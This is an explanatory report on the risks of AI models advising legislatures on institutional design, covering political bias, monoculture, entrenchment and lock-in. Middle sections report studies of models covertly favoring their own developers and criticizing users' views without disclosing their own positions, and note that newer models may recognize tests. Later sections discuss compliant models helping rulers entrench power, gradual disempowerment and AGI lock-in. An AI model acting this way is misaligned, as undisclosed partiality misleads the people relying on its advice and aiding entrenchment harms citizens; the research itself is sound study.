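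Some models also treat countries differently. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports on a Meta Oversight Board study in which Claude would write a pamphlet criticizing Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. A reformer who wanted to limit royal power in Thailand might therefore get less help than one in Britain, although drafting a constitution is a different request from writing a pamphlet.

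Before choosing an advisor, the region could test which parties a model's votes resemble. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) does this by comparing how models would vote on parliamentary business with how parties actually voted. The new assembly has no voting record yet, but the region could use the national parliament's.

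### From a leaning to a recommendation

A model could have a leaning without letting it affect its advice. To measure how often this happens, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, gave six models 220 questions with no accepted answer, including 50 on public policy. They first made each model choose a side six times per question and treated its usual choice as its position. Then, in new conversations, they asked it either to argue for a given side or to help a user who already leaned one way.

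Two AI judges scored each reply from −4 to 4, with positive scores for replies that supported the model's own side. Write s₁ for the score when the user shares the model's position and s₂ for the score when the user leans the other way. The influence of the model's position is then

(s₁ + s₂) / 2,

and the influence of the user's is

(s₁ − s₂) / 2.

A model that always backs the user scores 4 and −4, so the user's position has an influence of 4 and the model's own position has an influence of 0. A model that always backs its own side scores 4 both times, so the two influences are reversed.

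All six models argued for either side at nearly full strength when asked to, but they differed widely when helping users think through policy questions. GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user. Grok 4.6 pushed its own side more. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of replies, though for different reasons. When forced to choose, Sonnet took a strong position on 4% of the policy questions and Muse on 73%, yet Muse never stated a view of its own in 282 replies.

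AI companies commonly test for political bias by asking a model to argue each side of an issue. An assembly would learn almost nothing from such a test about how the model would advise it. One of the three compliant models would mostly repeat the assembly's own views with better arguments, while Grok would more often express views of its own.

The models also seldom revealed their positions. Across all subjects, when users described a choice as hypothetical, replies one-sidedly criticized the user's view 46% of the time if it conflicted with the model's position and 16% of the time if it didn't. Of the critical replies, 85% included no statement that the model had a view. Even a model that follows the user may have a position that would show in another situation. Ministral followed users' political leanings almost completely, but Pradhan and colleagues could read Ministral's position from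 its internal activity with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%.

They used one English prompt template for each kind of request. The users always stated a preference, so they didn't test what happens when an assembly asks an open question about its court. They also have no human ratings to check the AI judges against.

### Advice about AI itself

An advisor's developer has a conflict of interest if the region asks, for example, whether AI companies should pay for harm their systems cause. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. In one of their 25 prompts, they asked whether a story was a reason to regulate the company more.

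Finke and Casper scored partiality from −1 to 1, where 1 means a company's models are entirely favorable about it and entirely unfavorable about the others. The scores were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI, with no clear partiality for Google, Meta or Alibaba. Someone reading a single answer couldn't detect effects of this size. For each of the first four companies, the newest model was the least partial. This may be real progress, or newer models may be better at recognizing tests. The study can't show whether any company intended the effect.

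Other tests suggest how such partiality might enter a policy memo. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for research papers to help a user decide whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one. One paper argues that employees can make their own work more meaningful, which is a reason to accept the duller job. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of its answers about offers from Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no bias toward their own company on this task, and Google's leaned slightly against theirs. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies. But the reading lists are a practical example of the honest but one-sided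 selection that Holland and colleagues modeled.

Models may also favor AI in general. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026), 11 models gave advice on investments, studies, careers and startups. AI appeared in 75% of their top-five lists and usually came first. That could be good advice, so the researchers also asked for salary estimates, which they could check. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by about 10%, but the AI jobs in the matched records paid 2.7% more.

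None of these experiments asked for help with an AI law, so it is unclear how far the results apply to one. The assembly could guard against a model's loyalty to one company by also consulting a model from a company that the law wouldn't affect. But this wouldn't remove a preference for AI that both models share, and all 11 models tested overestimated pay by a larger margin for AI jobs than for comparable ones.

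### Forty constitutions for AI agents

In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had language models write constitutions for an imaginary nation of AI agents in a virtual world. In each session, one model played every part: a neutral secretary, an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian, a communitarian and an expert on digital rights. Half the sessions added an authoritarian called the Hegemon, and half made the virtual world accessible to humans. The debaters drafted proposals separately, responded to the anonymized proposals and made final arguments. The secretary then wrote a constitution, and the debaters voted on it line by line. Six model families produced 40 constitutions with 627 clauses.

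The constitutions shared a set of basic provisions, including protection against arbitrary termination, a guaranteed minimum of computing power, due process and special protection for vulnerable agents. All 40 banned "digital slavery". The prompt partly explains this agreement, because it required rights, obligations, red lines and protections for vulnerable groups.

Above that floor, each model family emphasized different topics. Z-AI's model devoted 50% of its clauses to freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. DeepSeek and Gemini gave about 20% to red lines and harm, compared with about 8% for Mistral and Z-AI. Each family had only four or eight sessions, so these shares are rough. Even so, an assembly that asked an AI for a bill of rights would influence its contents by choosing a model.

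Most of the ideas combined familiar law with facts about AI. For example, the privacy of the home became an encrypted memory space to which only the agent holds the key. Ricaud and Galushko measured how far each clause's text was from 190 constitutional and human-rights documents and from five digital-rights instruments. Only one clause, a limit on how much computing power an agent may use to copy itself, was extremely far from both groups.

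For institutional design, the clauses' omissions are more worrying than their lack of originality. Of 86 clauses on ending an agent, only 18 specified who could do so, and 27 required due process or a judgment without specifying who would provide it. Human constitutions offer plenty of examples of how to fill these gaps. If an article on dismissing judges had the same gap, the region's judges would have a right that nobody was responsible for enforcing. The format may partly explain the omissions, because the secretary had to fit everything into two to four articles.

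The debates made less difference than their cast of characters might suggest. The Hegemon had no detectable effect on the constitutions, and in two families it voted for every provision. The digital-rights expert supplied 36% of the clauses that had an identifiable source, more than twice the share of any other debater. Ricaud and Galushko attribute this to the expert's file name, which came first alphabetically and so let the expert propose first in every session. Nobody had intended the file name to influence what the constitutions protected.

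Only 13 of the 40 constitutions mentioned humans. Nine came from the 20 sessions in which people could enter the virtual world and four from the other 20, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Gemini and Mistral wrote 27 of the 33 clauses that mentioned humans.

This doesn't mean that an AI advisor would leave out the region's citizens. The models were writing for AI agents and nobody asked them for rules about people, whereas a human constitution is about people from the start. The worry more likely to apply to human institutions is that models may leave out groups the prompt doesn't mention, such as residents without citizenship or a neighboring region that shares a river. Most of the six models were also small or inexpensive, and stronger models might leave out less.

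### If many legislatures ask the same few models

If many legislatures take advice from a few base models, they could all absorb the same assumptions. This would be a monoculture, in which decision makers rely on the same or similar models and so make the same mistakes. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarizes a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a group can be worse off when all its members adopt the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is better than any alternative each member has. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) applies this argument to legal bodies that all adopt one system.

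Legislatures also learn from one another's experiments, and they can't if all the experiments are the same. Suppose 20 regions each design a health agency, and the true values of their designs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the regions can see which design works best and all copy it, they end up with a design worth 1.87 on average. If all 20 instead adopt one advisor's design, worth 1 on average, they do better at first, but they have no other designs to compare it with, so they stay at 1.

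How much variety helps depends on how well the regions can tell which design is best. If their errors in judging the results have a standard deviation of 2, copying the apparent winner gives them only 0.84, and they would do better to follow the advisor. Health agencies treat patients every year, so regions may learn from one another's mistakes. Regions probably learn much less about constitutional courts, where even a large difference between designs can take decades to detect.

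Using several different advisors could preserve much of the benefit. If three advisors each recommended an independent design, worth 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, the best of the three would average 1.85, almost as good as 20 separate experiments. The gain would be smaller if the advisors shared some of the same errors, as correlated reviewers do.

The greater danger with courts is that they all fail for the same reason. If each design has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, 20 separate designs will include two flawed ones on average. Twenty copies of one design will also include two on average, but only because there is a 10% chance that all 20 are flawed and a 90% chance that none are. If all 20 were flawed, no region would have a neighbor with a working court to copy.

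In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than critics have supposed, even though Raghavan helped formalize the original worry. They argue that some common objections to it fail and that the rest are not decisive. Their examples are hiring, lending and criminal justice, so the value of legislative experiments is a somewhat separate question.

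There is no clear evidence yet that AI is making laws more alike. Decker found that its use in Congress had not changed the bills members proposed, and the leanings described above differ a lot between models. Models that do what they are asked would also give each legislature advice that fits its own politics. Laws therefore seem more likely to converge in provisions that nobody thought to ask about, such as what happens when a nominating commission's vote is tied.

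### Getting variety back

Human drafters copy one another too. Ricaud and Galushko cite comparative lawyers who think law develops mainly by borrowing from other systems. So if an AI advisor replaces a consultant who recommends the same constitution everywhere, variety might increase.

A detailed prompt can help, as the reversal under originalism shows. The assembly could describe the region's history, parties and legal tradition and ask for designs that suit them. Just asking for something different may not be enough. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* cites an experiment with coordination games in which people diverged when the payoffs rewarded it, but language models stayed about as similar to one another as before. Ricaud and Galushko suggest combining several models so that each can compensate for the others' blind spots, though this costs more.

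A region could also train its own model, but most local models would start from the same few base models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes evidence that systems built on shared components tend to exclude the same people. It also notes that many equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, but that standard training often doesn't produce this variety unless developers aim for it.

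Light retraining may leave a base model's biases in place. In the European Parliament tests, an inexpensive form of retraining failed to reduce gender bias in two open models. Gender bias is a different kind of bias, but the finding should make the region cautious about downloading a popular model, adding its own statutes and treating the result as a local advisor. Training a model from scratch would avoid inheriting another model's assumptions, but a region of two million people hasn't produced nearly enough law to train one.

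## How could a design recommended by AI become hard to undo?

Suppose the region adopts the mixed commission, and the governing party learns to fill most of the seats with its allies. How long this flaw lasts depends on how likely politicians are to repeal the design in any given year. If the chance is 5%, the design has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of lasting fifty years. If it is 0.5%, the design has about a 78% chance (0.995⁵⁰). Over those fifty years, the flawed commission would operate for an average of 18 years at the higher repeal rate and 44 years at the lower one.

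Ordinary persistence can keep a rule in place even if nobody defends it, because repeal takes time and votes, people have arranged their affairs around the rule, and other business seems more urgent. Deliberate entrenchment means making a rule harder to change on purpose, for example by requiring three quarters of the assembly to agree. Value lock-in is a much more extreme state in which one set of values governs institutions and people can no longer realistically revise it. The region could keep a bad court for a century without value lock-in, as long as its citizens could still come to want a different court and get one.

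Policies can be hard to undo even when AI has no part in them. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 policies that US states had put to close referendums since 1900, according to Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). Policies that narrowly passed should otherwise resemble those that narrowly failed, so comparing the two shows the effect of passing. Passing raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. This implies that states repealed at most about 0.9% of the policies a year on average, since at 5% a year fewer than 1% would survive a century. But the policies included good ones, so the result doesn't show how quickly states get rid of bad ones.

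### Amendment thresholds

Small changes to an amendment rule can have large effects. Suppose the share of assembly members who favor repeal varies from year to year around 50%, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Support would reach two thirds in 4.8% of years and three quarters in 0.6%. Raising the threshold from two thirds to three quarters would increase the flawed commission's chance of lasting fifty years from 9% to 73%. The true figures would differ because real opinion carries over from one year to the next. An assembly that asks its advisor to "protect" the court could get either threshold in the draft, and members might not see much difference between them.

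In 2013, a government that had come to power in a coup in Fiji issued a constitution by decree, with one of the highest thresholds for amendment in the world. Amendments needed the support of three quarters of parliament and then three quarters of all registered voters, so at 80% turnout, 94% of those voting would have had to say yes. The constitution also prohibited any change to these requirements. *Annual Review of Constitution-Building* (Abebe, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the democracy organization International IDEA, describes these rules and how Fiji got around them.

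In March 2025 a bill to lower the thresholds for amending Fiji's constitution failed by one vote. The government then asked the Supreme Court for an advisory opinion. The judges refused to recognize the prohibition and reduced the requirements to a two-thirds majority in parliament and a simple majority of those voting. Abebe and colleagues call the ruling strikingly bold, but find it hard to see how Fiji could otherwise have amended its constitution without breaking with it altogether.

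A high amendment threshold can stop a divided democratic legislature but do little to restrain a ruler whose party holds nearly all the seats. The Gambia's constitution also dates from after a coup, and most amendments need three quarters of the National Assembly. A proposed replacement won 35 of 56 votes in July 2025, seven short, and would also have failed under a two-thirds rule. Yet Yahya Jammeh, who led the coup and then ruled for two decades, had amended the same constitution 52 times.

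### Groups that defend the design

A flawed rule usually benefits somebody. If the region's revenue formula costs each of its two million residents $5 a year and gives the proceeds to ten towns, each town gains $1 million. The ten mayors have good reason to fight for the formula, while hardly any resident has a reason to study it.

Those who benefit from a design may also control the votes needed to repeal it. In Bangladesh's election of February 2026, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party won over two thirds of the seats with just under half of the vote. In a referendum, over 68% of voters backed a reform charter that included a second chamber chosen by proportional representation, which would dilute the party's advantage from the existing electoral system. The party has reservations about that chamber, and only it has enough seats to supply the supermajority needed for a constitutional amendment.

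These defenders appear whether a person or an AI system proposed the rule. If the health agency came to run on one company's AI software, that company could become another defender, because it would have a financial interest in keeping the agency as it was.

### Losing the skill to draft an alternative

Repealing a rule also requires something to replace it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop developing a skill because they expect AI to take it over, which makes the takeover more likely. The paper is discussing the economy, but an assembly could lose the lawyers who would draft a replacement rule in the same way. If a tenth of the drafting office's remaining lawyers left each year and the assembly hired no one new, 35% would remain after ten years and 12% after twenty, even though nobody had decided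 to close the office.

At that point the assembly would keep its legal right to reject the advisor's designs, but rejecting them would be difficult. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this argument about organizations in general that depend on AI, and adds that retained human expertise and tested fallback systems make it easier to do without it. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, goes further, simulating institutions whose skills decline beyond recovery within decades. However, that result follows from the equations Sahoo assumed rather than from data about real institutions.

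A good reply to this worry is that AI makes drafting easy, so an opposition party that once needed a team of lawyers to write a rival constitution could now have one in minutes. The scarce skill would be judging which draft suits the region. Bangladesh's constitutional reform commission, for example, gathered views from tens of thousands of households and used foreign examples mainly to frame problems and possible solutions. It proposed term limits for prime ministers, which are unusual in parliamentary systems, so an advisor that relied on common practice might not have suggested them.

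No one has yet measured a loss of drafting skill caused by AI, although Politico's sources worried about congressional staff who draft with it.

### Models that learn from their own advice

Suppose ten regions adopt mixed commissions because a model recommended them. Their constitutions, and the articles that lawyers write about them, then become part of the next model's training data. Mixed commissions are more common and better supported in that data than before, so the new model recommends them more confidently, though nobody has learned anything new about how well they work.

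Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model this kind of loop mathematically. One AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how often commissions deadlock. Each person keeps collecting noisy but unbiased measurements. In every round, the AI system combines everyone's current beliefs and reports the result, and people combine that report with their own measurements. The AI system gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI system's report a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. People's one mistake is to treat the report as independent evidence when it already contains their own earlier beliefs.

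Any confidence in the AI system's report reaches N − 1 people, who each discount it by λ₂. It then returns through their beliefs, which the AI system discounts by λ₁. A round trip therefore multiplies it by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If each round trip multiplies the echo by more than 1, the echo grows faster than new evidence comes in, and the group becomes ever more certain of a false value. Otherwise, the group converges on the truth. With 100 assemblies consulting one model and both weights at 0.2, each round trip multiplies the echo by 4. With both weights at 0.05, it multiplies the echo by 0.25, so the echo dies out.

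In this result, the error persists even though honest measurements continue forever. But this depends on people never noticing that they are hearing their own views again. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and sources of AI ability that don't depend on human beliefs would work against lock-in. They also note that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group, so a large group doesn't automatically cause the problem.

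They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, each holding an opinion on a disputed question from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority" that seemed to be an expert but only summarized the group's opinions. On all four questions, opinions ended up bunched near one extreme. Real people might well behave differently, since the models were told how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence.

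The third test used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 real conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts people mentioned and measured how varied they were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to an updated model, consistent with the hypothesis. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety pointed downward after updates, but only two of the effects were statistically significant.

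This evidence is suggestive at best. Updates might have changed what people used the models for, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. People can also write about fewer subjects without adopting a false belief, let alone one they can't give up.

Other research suggests the loop may be avoidable. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes models trained to track where reports come from, so that they don't count a repeated claim as new evidence. In a simulated loop, this training reduced errors by 65–77% in one family of models and 79–91% in another. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which stories became less varied as AI-only groups revised them, while groups that included people balanced creativity and variety better. Tracking sources would be difficult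 for laws, though, because legislatures rarely record which provisions a model suggested.

### AI enforcement and very long lock-in

Until now, even the most entrenched rules have needed people to carry them out. Officials can use discretion, soldiers can refuse orders, and judges can do what Fiji's did. If AI systems enforced a constitution exactly as its drafters had written it, people could lose these ways of escaping its rules.

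In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), if developed, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

The argument starts with how goals are stored. A written constitution leaves out most of what its writers thought, so later readers have to guess how it applies to new situations. A stored AI mind could answer questions about those situations. Copies can protect it from damage. If each copy of a piece of data independently has a 1% chance of corruption, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. Keeping the copies in different parts of the world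 would prevent a local disaster from destroying them all.

The institution also has to keep pursuing its goals, which is harder if an AI system's values might change as it learns about the world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest regularly restarting systems from a tested state and having unchanged copies of the original supervise those that have learned more. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares consulting such copies to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, to interpret the US Constitution. An institution that feared change enough could even forbid the study of ideas that might change its values.

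Finally, the institution would have to be secure against overthrow. Past regimes fell to foreign armies, lost their leaders to old age, faced new technologies and ideas, or lost the support of their own soldiers. AI systems don't age, and an army of loyal machines wouldn't mutiny. Foreign intervention would no longer be a threat if the institution already dominated the world militarily and economically.

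The conclusion depends heavily on these assumptions. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI system exactly the goals its makers intend, though the three authors think people could solve this problem sufficiently well, given enough time and effort. They consider the claims about storage and dominance solid, but are less sure that AI systems' values would never drift. They argue that such stability is feasible, not that anyone will choose it. A region of two million people couldn't achieve it alone, because the national government could step in.

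MacAskill argues that rulers wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. They could use ten secure years to gain twenty more, and those twenty to gain another forty, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the flawed commission starts with a 5% yearly chance of repeal, but its defenders halve that chance every ten years. It then has a 37% chance of lasting fifty years and a 36% chance of lasting forever. If the yearly chance stayed constant, however small, someone would eventually repeal the commission.

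### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their institutions even if nobody means to entrench anything. They observe that governments serve citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because governments need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

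AI could reduce governments' dependence on their citizens everywhere. If machines did most of the work, governments could tax AI companies' profits instead of people's wages. AI could also staff the administration and the security forces, which would make protest less effective. Elections might continue while politicians asked AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was. Politicians who follow an advisor this closely have given up what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, meaning effective control over decisions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would also lose the leverage to take it back.

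Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the loss of human influence, because companies and countries that keep people in charge will fall behind those that don't. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to keep in others. For example, companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could lobby against laws meant to protect workers' influence. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could become effectively irreversible, even if each AI system does what its designers intend.

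The sociological objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse and show society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People have historically resisted, reinterpreted and redirected new technologies, and Jedlička expects the mere prospect of very advanced AI to cause major social conflict.

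There are already small examples of resistance. South Africa withdrew its AI policy within sixteen days, and South Korean politicians objected when their president cited a chatbot. But in both cases people had something specific to object to, whereas a legislature that relied a little more on its advisor each year might never provoke a similar protest. Neither side can yet cite a society that has gone through the whole process, so they disagree mostly about how well it can be predicted from history.

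### Rulers who want the rules to last

Some rulers want to entrench their power and already know how. The review by Abebe and colleagues describes five countries where constitutional reforms in 2025 helped incumbents keep power.

| Country | What the reform did | How it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Chad | Lengthened presidential terms from five years to seven and abolished the two-term limit | The presidency called it a "technical revision", which needs no referendum |
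| Djibouti | Removed the age limit of 75, which would have barred the president, and barred candidates who had lived abroad in the past five years, with an exception for official missions | Two unanimous votes in an assembly the ruling coalition controls |
| El Salvador | Abolished presidential term limits | One legislature adopted and ratified it in under four hours, after a 2024 change had removed the need for a second legislature |
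| Guinea | Left out an earlier ban on the transitional leader running for president | A referendum that the opposition boycotted |
| Nicaragua | Made the president's wife co-president and put the courts under the presidency's coordination | The government amended 148 of 198 provisions under the procedure for "partial" reforms |

None of this required AI, and these countries were part of a wider pattern. ConstitutionNet's *A Year in Constitution-Building* reports that only a few countries added democratic safeguards to their constitutions in 2025, while anti-democratic actors used amendments to concentrate power in the executive, undermine the rule of law or encroach on human rights.

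A compliant AI advisor could make such reforms easier. A ruler now needs lawyers who know the constitution well, and they might refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. A model could search the text for the procedure that requires the fewest votes, or for a prohibition that a new draft could remove by omitting it. The compliant models that Pradhan and colleagues tested might well help with this, though some models might refuse to help entrench a ruler.

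Developers would find it hard to make a model refuse the right requests, because many of the individual provisions look ordinary. Plenty of democracies have residence requirements for candidates, and Abebe and colleagues note that presidents often lead political parties. A model that drafted one clause at a time might not detect how the clauses fit together. If developers made it refuse anything that touched on term limits or courts, it would also refuse to help reformers trying to restore them. But the opposition can use the same tools. It could have exposed an omission like Guinea's within minutes by asking a model to list every protection in the old constitution that is missing from the new one.

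### The case for binding the future

One of the main purposes of a constitution is to make rules hard to change. The political theorist Jon Elster cited a familiar description of constitutions as chains that people put on while sober to restrain themselves when drunk. A court would be of little use if the government could abolish it whenever the government lost a case. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent, and that a good institution might resist all but a few approved kinds of change, such as democratic votes.

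Rules that change too easily also do harm. In Hungary, the Fidesz party replaced the constitution without the opposition's support. Tisza, the party that succeeded Fidesz in government, won a similarly large majority in 2026 and quickly began to amend that constitution. The region's towns would have trouble planning a school or a hospital if each new majority rewrote the revenue formula.

Attempts to make institutions permanent have mostly failed. Fiji has had four constitutions since 1970. El Salvador's constitution prohibits amending the principle that presidents can't succeed themselves, but the legislature removed the term limit anyway. This record suggests that an AI advisor's flawed designs could be undone, but also that the safeguards in its good designs may not last. MacAskill replies that the past is a poor guide because death, rebellion and rivals have always limited rulers, and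 future technology could remove those limits. That may be true of AGI, but today's AI advisors produce documents that people still have to enforce.

Whether entrenchment is worthwhile depends on how likely the design is to be good. Suppose a good court is worth 1 to the region each year, a flawed court is worth −3, and the recommended design has an 80% chance of being good. An average year is then worth 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2. Over fifty years, the expected total is 8.9 if the yearly chance of repeal is 0.5% and 3.7 if it is 5%, so entrenchment is worthwhile. But if the design has only a 70% chance of being good, an average year is worth −0.2, and entrenchment more than doubles the expected loss. An assembly that can't check its advisor's claims about the court can't reliably tell whether the chance is 80% or 70%.

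The region would do much better if politicians repealed flawed courts at 5% a year and good ones at 0.5%. The expected total would then be 24.4 with an 80% chance of a good design and 14.4 with a 70% chance. A higher amendment threshold can't create this difference in repeal rates by itself, because it protects good and flawed courts alike.

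## Are AI advisors riskier than the human experts they would replace?

If the region's assembly rejects its AI advisor, it still has to design a court and will probably ask somebody else for help. The flaws of AI advice therefore matter mainly in comparison with the alternatives, which include foreign consultants, law professors, lobbyists and, for many small bodies, no advice at all.

### The case for AI advisors

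Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, makes an ambitious case for AI advisors in the interview *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*. He starts by observing that people get more discretion when nobody can show they have violated a standard. A newspaper will fire a journalist who invents an interview, but one who reports selectively usually keeps the job, because there is no agreed standard for selective reporting. Most major policy decisions are also matters of judgment, so voters can't easily tell a reasonable mistake from an irresponsible one.

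Suppose tests showed that certain AI systems have better judgment than any person, and anyone could look up what those systems recommend. Shulman thinks a politician who ignored their advice would then look more like someone who had falsified a balance sheet than someone who had made an understandable mistake.

Shulman's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic. Local officials in Wuhan would have consulted advisors instructed to serve the Chinese government as a whole, and the advisors would have told them to report the unexplained illnesses instead of ignoring them. Halting travel out of Wuhan in November or December 2019 might have contained the virus. If it had spread anyway, advisors would have told President Trump that faster vaccines would help his reelection and identified the regulations and officials causing delays. They would also have recommended spending at least ten times as much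 on Operation Warp Speed, the American program that paid for mass production of vaccines before testing was complete. Shulman thinks officials resisted such spending partly because they feared blame for buying a vaccine that failed, and that they would have had less to fear if they could have cited trusted public advice.

Most of these are decisions within existing institutions, but Shulman expects the same advisors to recommend permanent changes that would prevent another such pandemic. The argument is strongest where an advisor can demonstrate good judgment. Advice on vaccine production proves right or wrong within months, so an advisor could earn trust there. It would deserve the same trust on constitutional courts only if its skill carried over to questions that nobody can check.

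Shulman also describes how rulers could choose the opposite kind of advisor. A regime might rate officials with a loyalty index and use AI to raise the scores. It could end up with leaders who sincerely believed its propaganda and made worse decisions because of it.

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber hopes that AI advisors could help rivals coordinate to avoid an uncontrolled race to build ever more capable AI. He imagines that every government and citizen has an advisor that reasons reliably and in ways the other advisors can trust. If the race is dangerous, all the advisors would say so, and everyone would know that everyone else had heard the same thing. Governments that would otherwise sabotage each other's AI systems out of fear could then agree to restraints and to ways of verifying them.

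The region's towns might benefit from something similar when they negotiate the revenue formula. If each town's advisor independently produced the same forecast of tax receipts, the towns could stop arguing about the forecast. They would still disagree about who should get the money, because every dollar one town gains comes from another. Shared reasoning helps most when mistrust keeps parties from achieving compatible goals.

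Goldhaber himself lists reasons for doubt, including flattery, biased developers, the difficulty of validating advice, and companies that falsely advertise their AI as truthful. The proposal also has an internal tension, because advisors that reason alike make agreement easier, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that AI could reduce mistakes and human prejudice in lawmaking. A system that catches errors a tired drafter would miss could do this without superhuman judgment. Coglianese also warned that legislators who rely on AI too much may stop thinking problems through.

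### How long constitutions last

Most constitutions written by people have not lasted long. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traced the constitutions of nearly every independent state from 1789 to 2006. Of 792 constitutional systems, 192 were still in force in 2006. The average lifespan was 17 years, half had ended by age 18, and only 19% reached 50. About 7% lasted less than two years. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by the same researchers, puts the median lifespan at 19 years.

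The average is 10.2 years in Africa, 12.4 in Latin America and 32 in Western Europe. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones found a mean of 43 years for Western Europe, the United States and Canada together, counting only replacements.

These figures don't measure how often experts give bad advice. Politicians bargain over constitutions and may ignore the experts they consult. Wars and coups end good constitutions along with bad ones, and replacing a dictator's constitution may be an improvement. But Elkins and colleagues note that scholars who advise constitution-makers don't always have systematic evidence about the consequences of the choices they discuss.

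A constitution's design seems to matter a good deal for its survival. Constitutions one standard deviation easier to amend than average had an estimated 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for those one standard deviation harder to amend. Elkins and colleagues think flexible rules let ambitious leaders adapt a constitution instead of abolishing it. Countries with flexible constitutions may also differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure, but the gap is very large.

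A three-quarters threshold for amendments can protect the region's court from repeal, but it may also make a future government more likely to discard the whole constitution, including the court. An advisor that only estimated how hard each article was to amend would miss that risk.

### Foreign advisors in Russia

Russia's privatization in the 1990s, in which the government very quickly transferred state enterprises to private owners, is a heavily contested case of expert advice on institutions. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had supported rapid mass privatization in Russia and elsewhere because they hoped the profit motive would revive failing industries. The revival didn't happen. Their paper *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) concludes that such a program tends to lead to massive self-dealing, in which managers and controlling shareholders enrich themselves at the company's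 expense, unless the country already has good institutions for preventing it, which Russia lacked.

Even after Russia's privatization program, one of the largest institutional reforms in history, experts couldn't agree on how much of its failure to blame on the design. *Lessons from Fiascos in Russian Corporate Governance*, by Fox and Heller, reports that most research blamed continued bureaucratic meddling, poor tax and economic policy, and a lack of skills. Fox and Heller blamed poor corporate governance, which they traced to the way Russia had structured privatization. Defenders of the program could reply that privatization was only one of several steps needed to free companies from politicians, and that Russia never completed the others.

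Some of the advisors also had a conflict of interest. Harvard Magazine's *Russia Case (and Dust) Settle* recounts that the US Agency for International Development granted $40 million to a Harvard institute's project to advise the Russian government. The Harvard Crimson reports that a federal judge found two of the advisors, the economist Andrei Shleifer and the lawyer Jonathan Hay, liable for fraud because they had made personal investments in Russia that their contracts prohibited.

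Harvard University (2005) announced that it would pay $26.5 million to settle a $120 million lawsuit. It said the court had upheld its position that it had committed no institutional wrongdoing. Shleifer agreed to pay $2 million but said he believed he would eventually have won. An investigative article summarized in Harvard Magazine's *HIID Denouement* found that the advisors had helped launch Russia's main stock exchange. It also quoted international observers who thought the advisors' conduct and the project's collapse had substantially damaged Russian reform.

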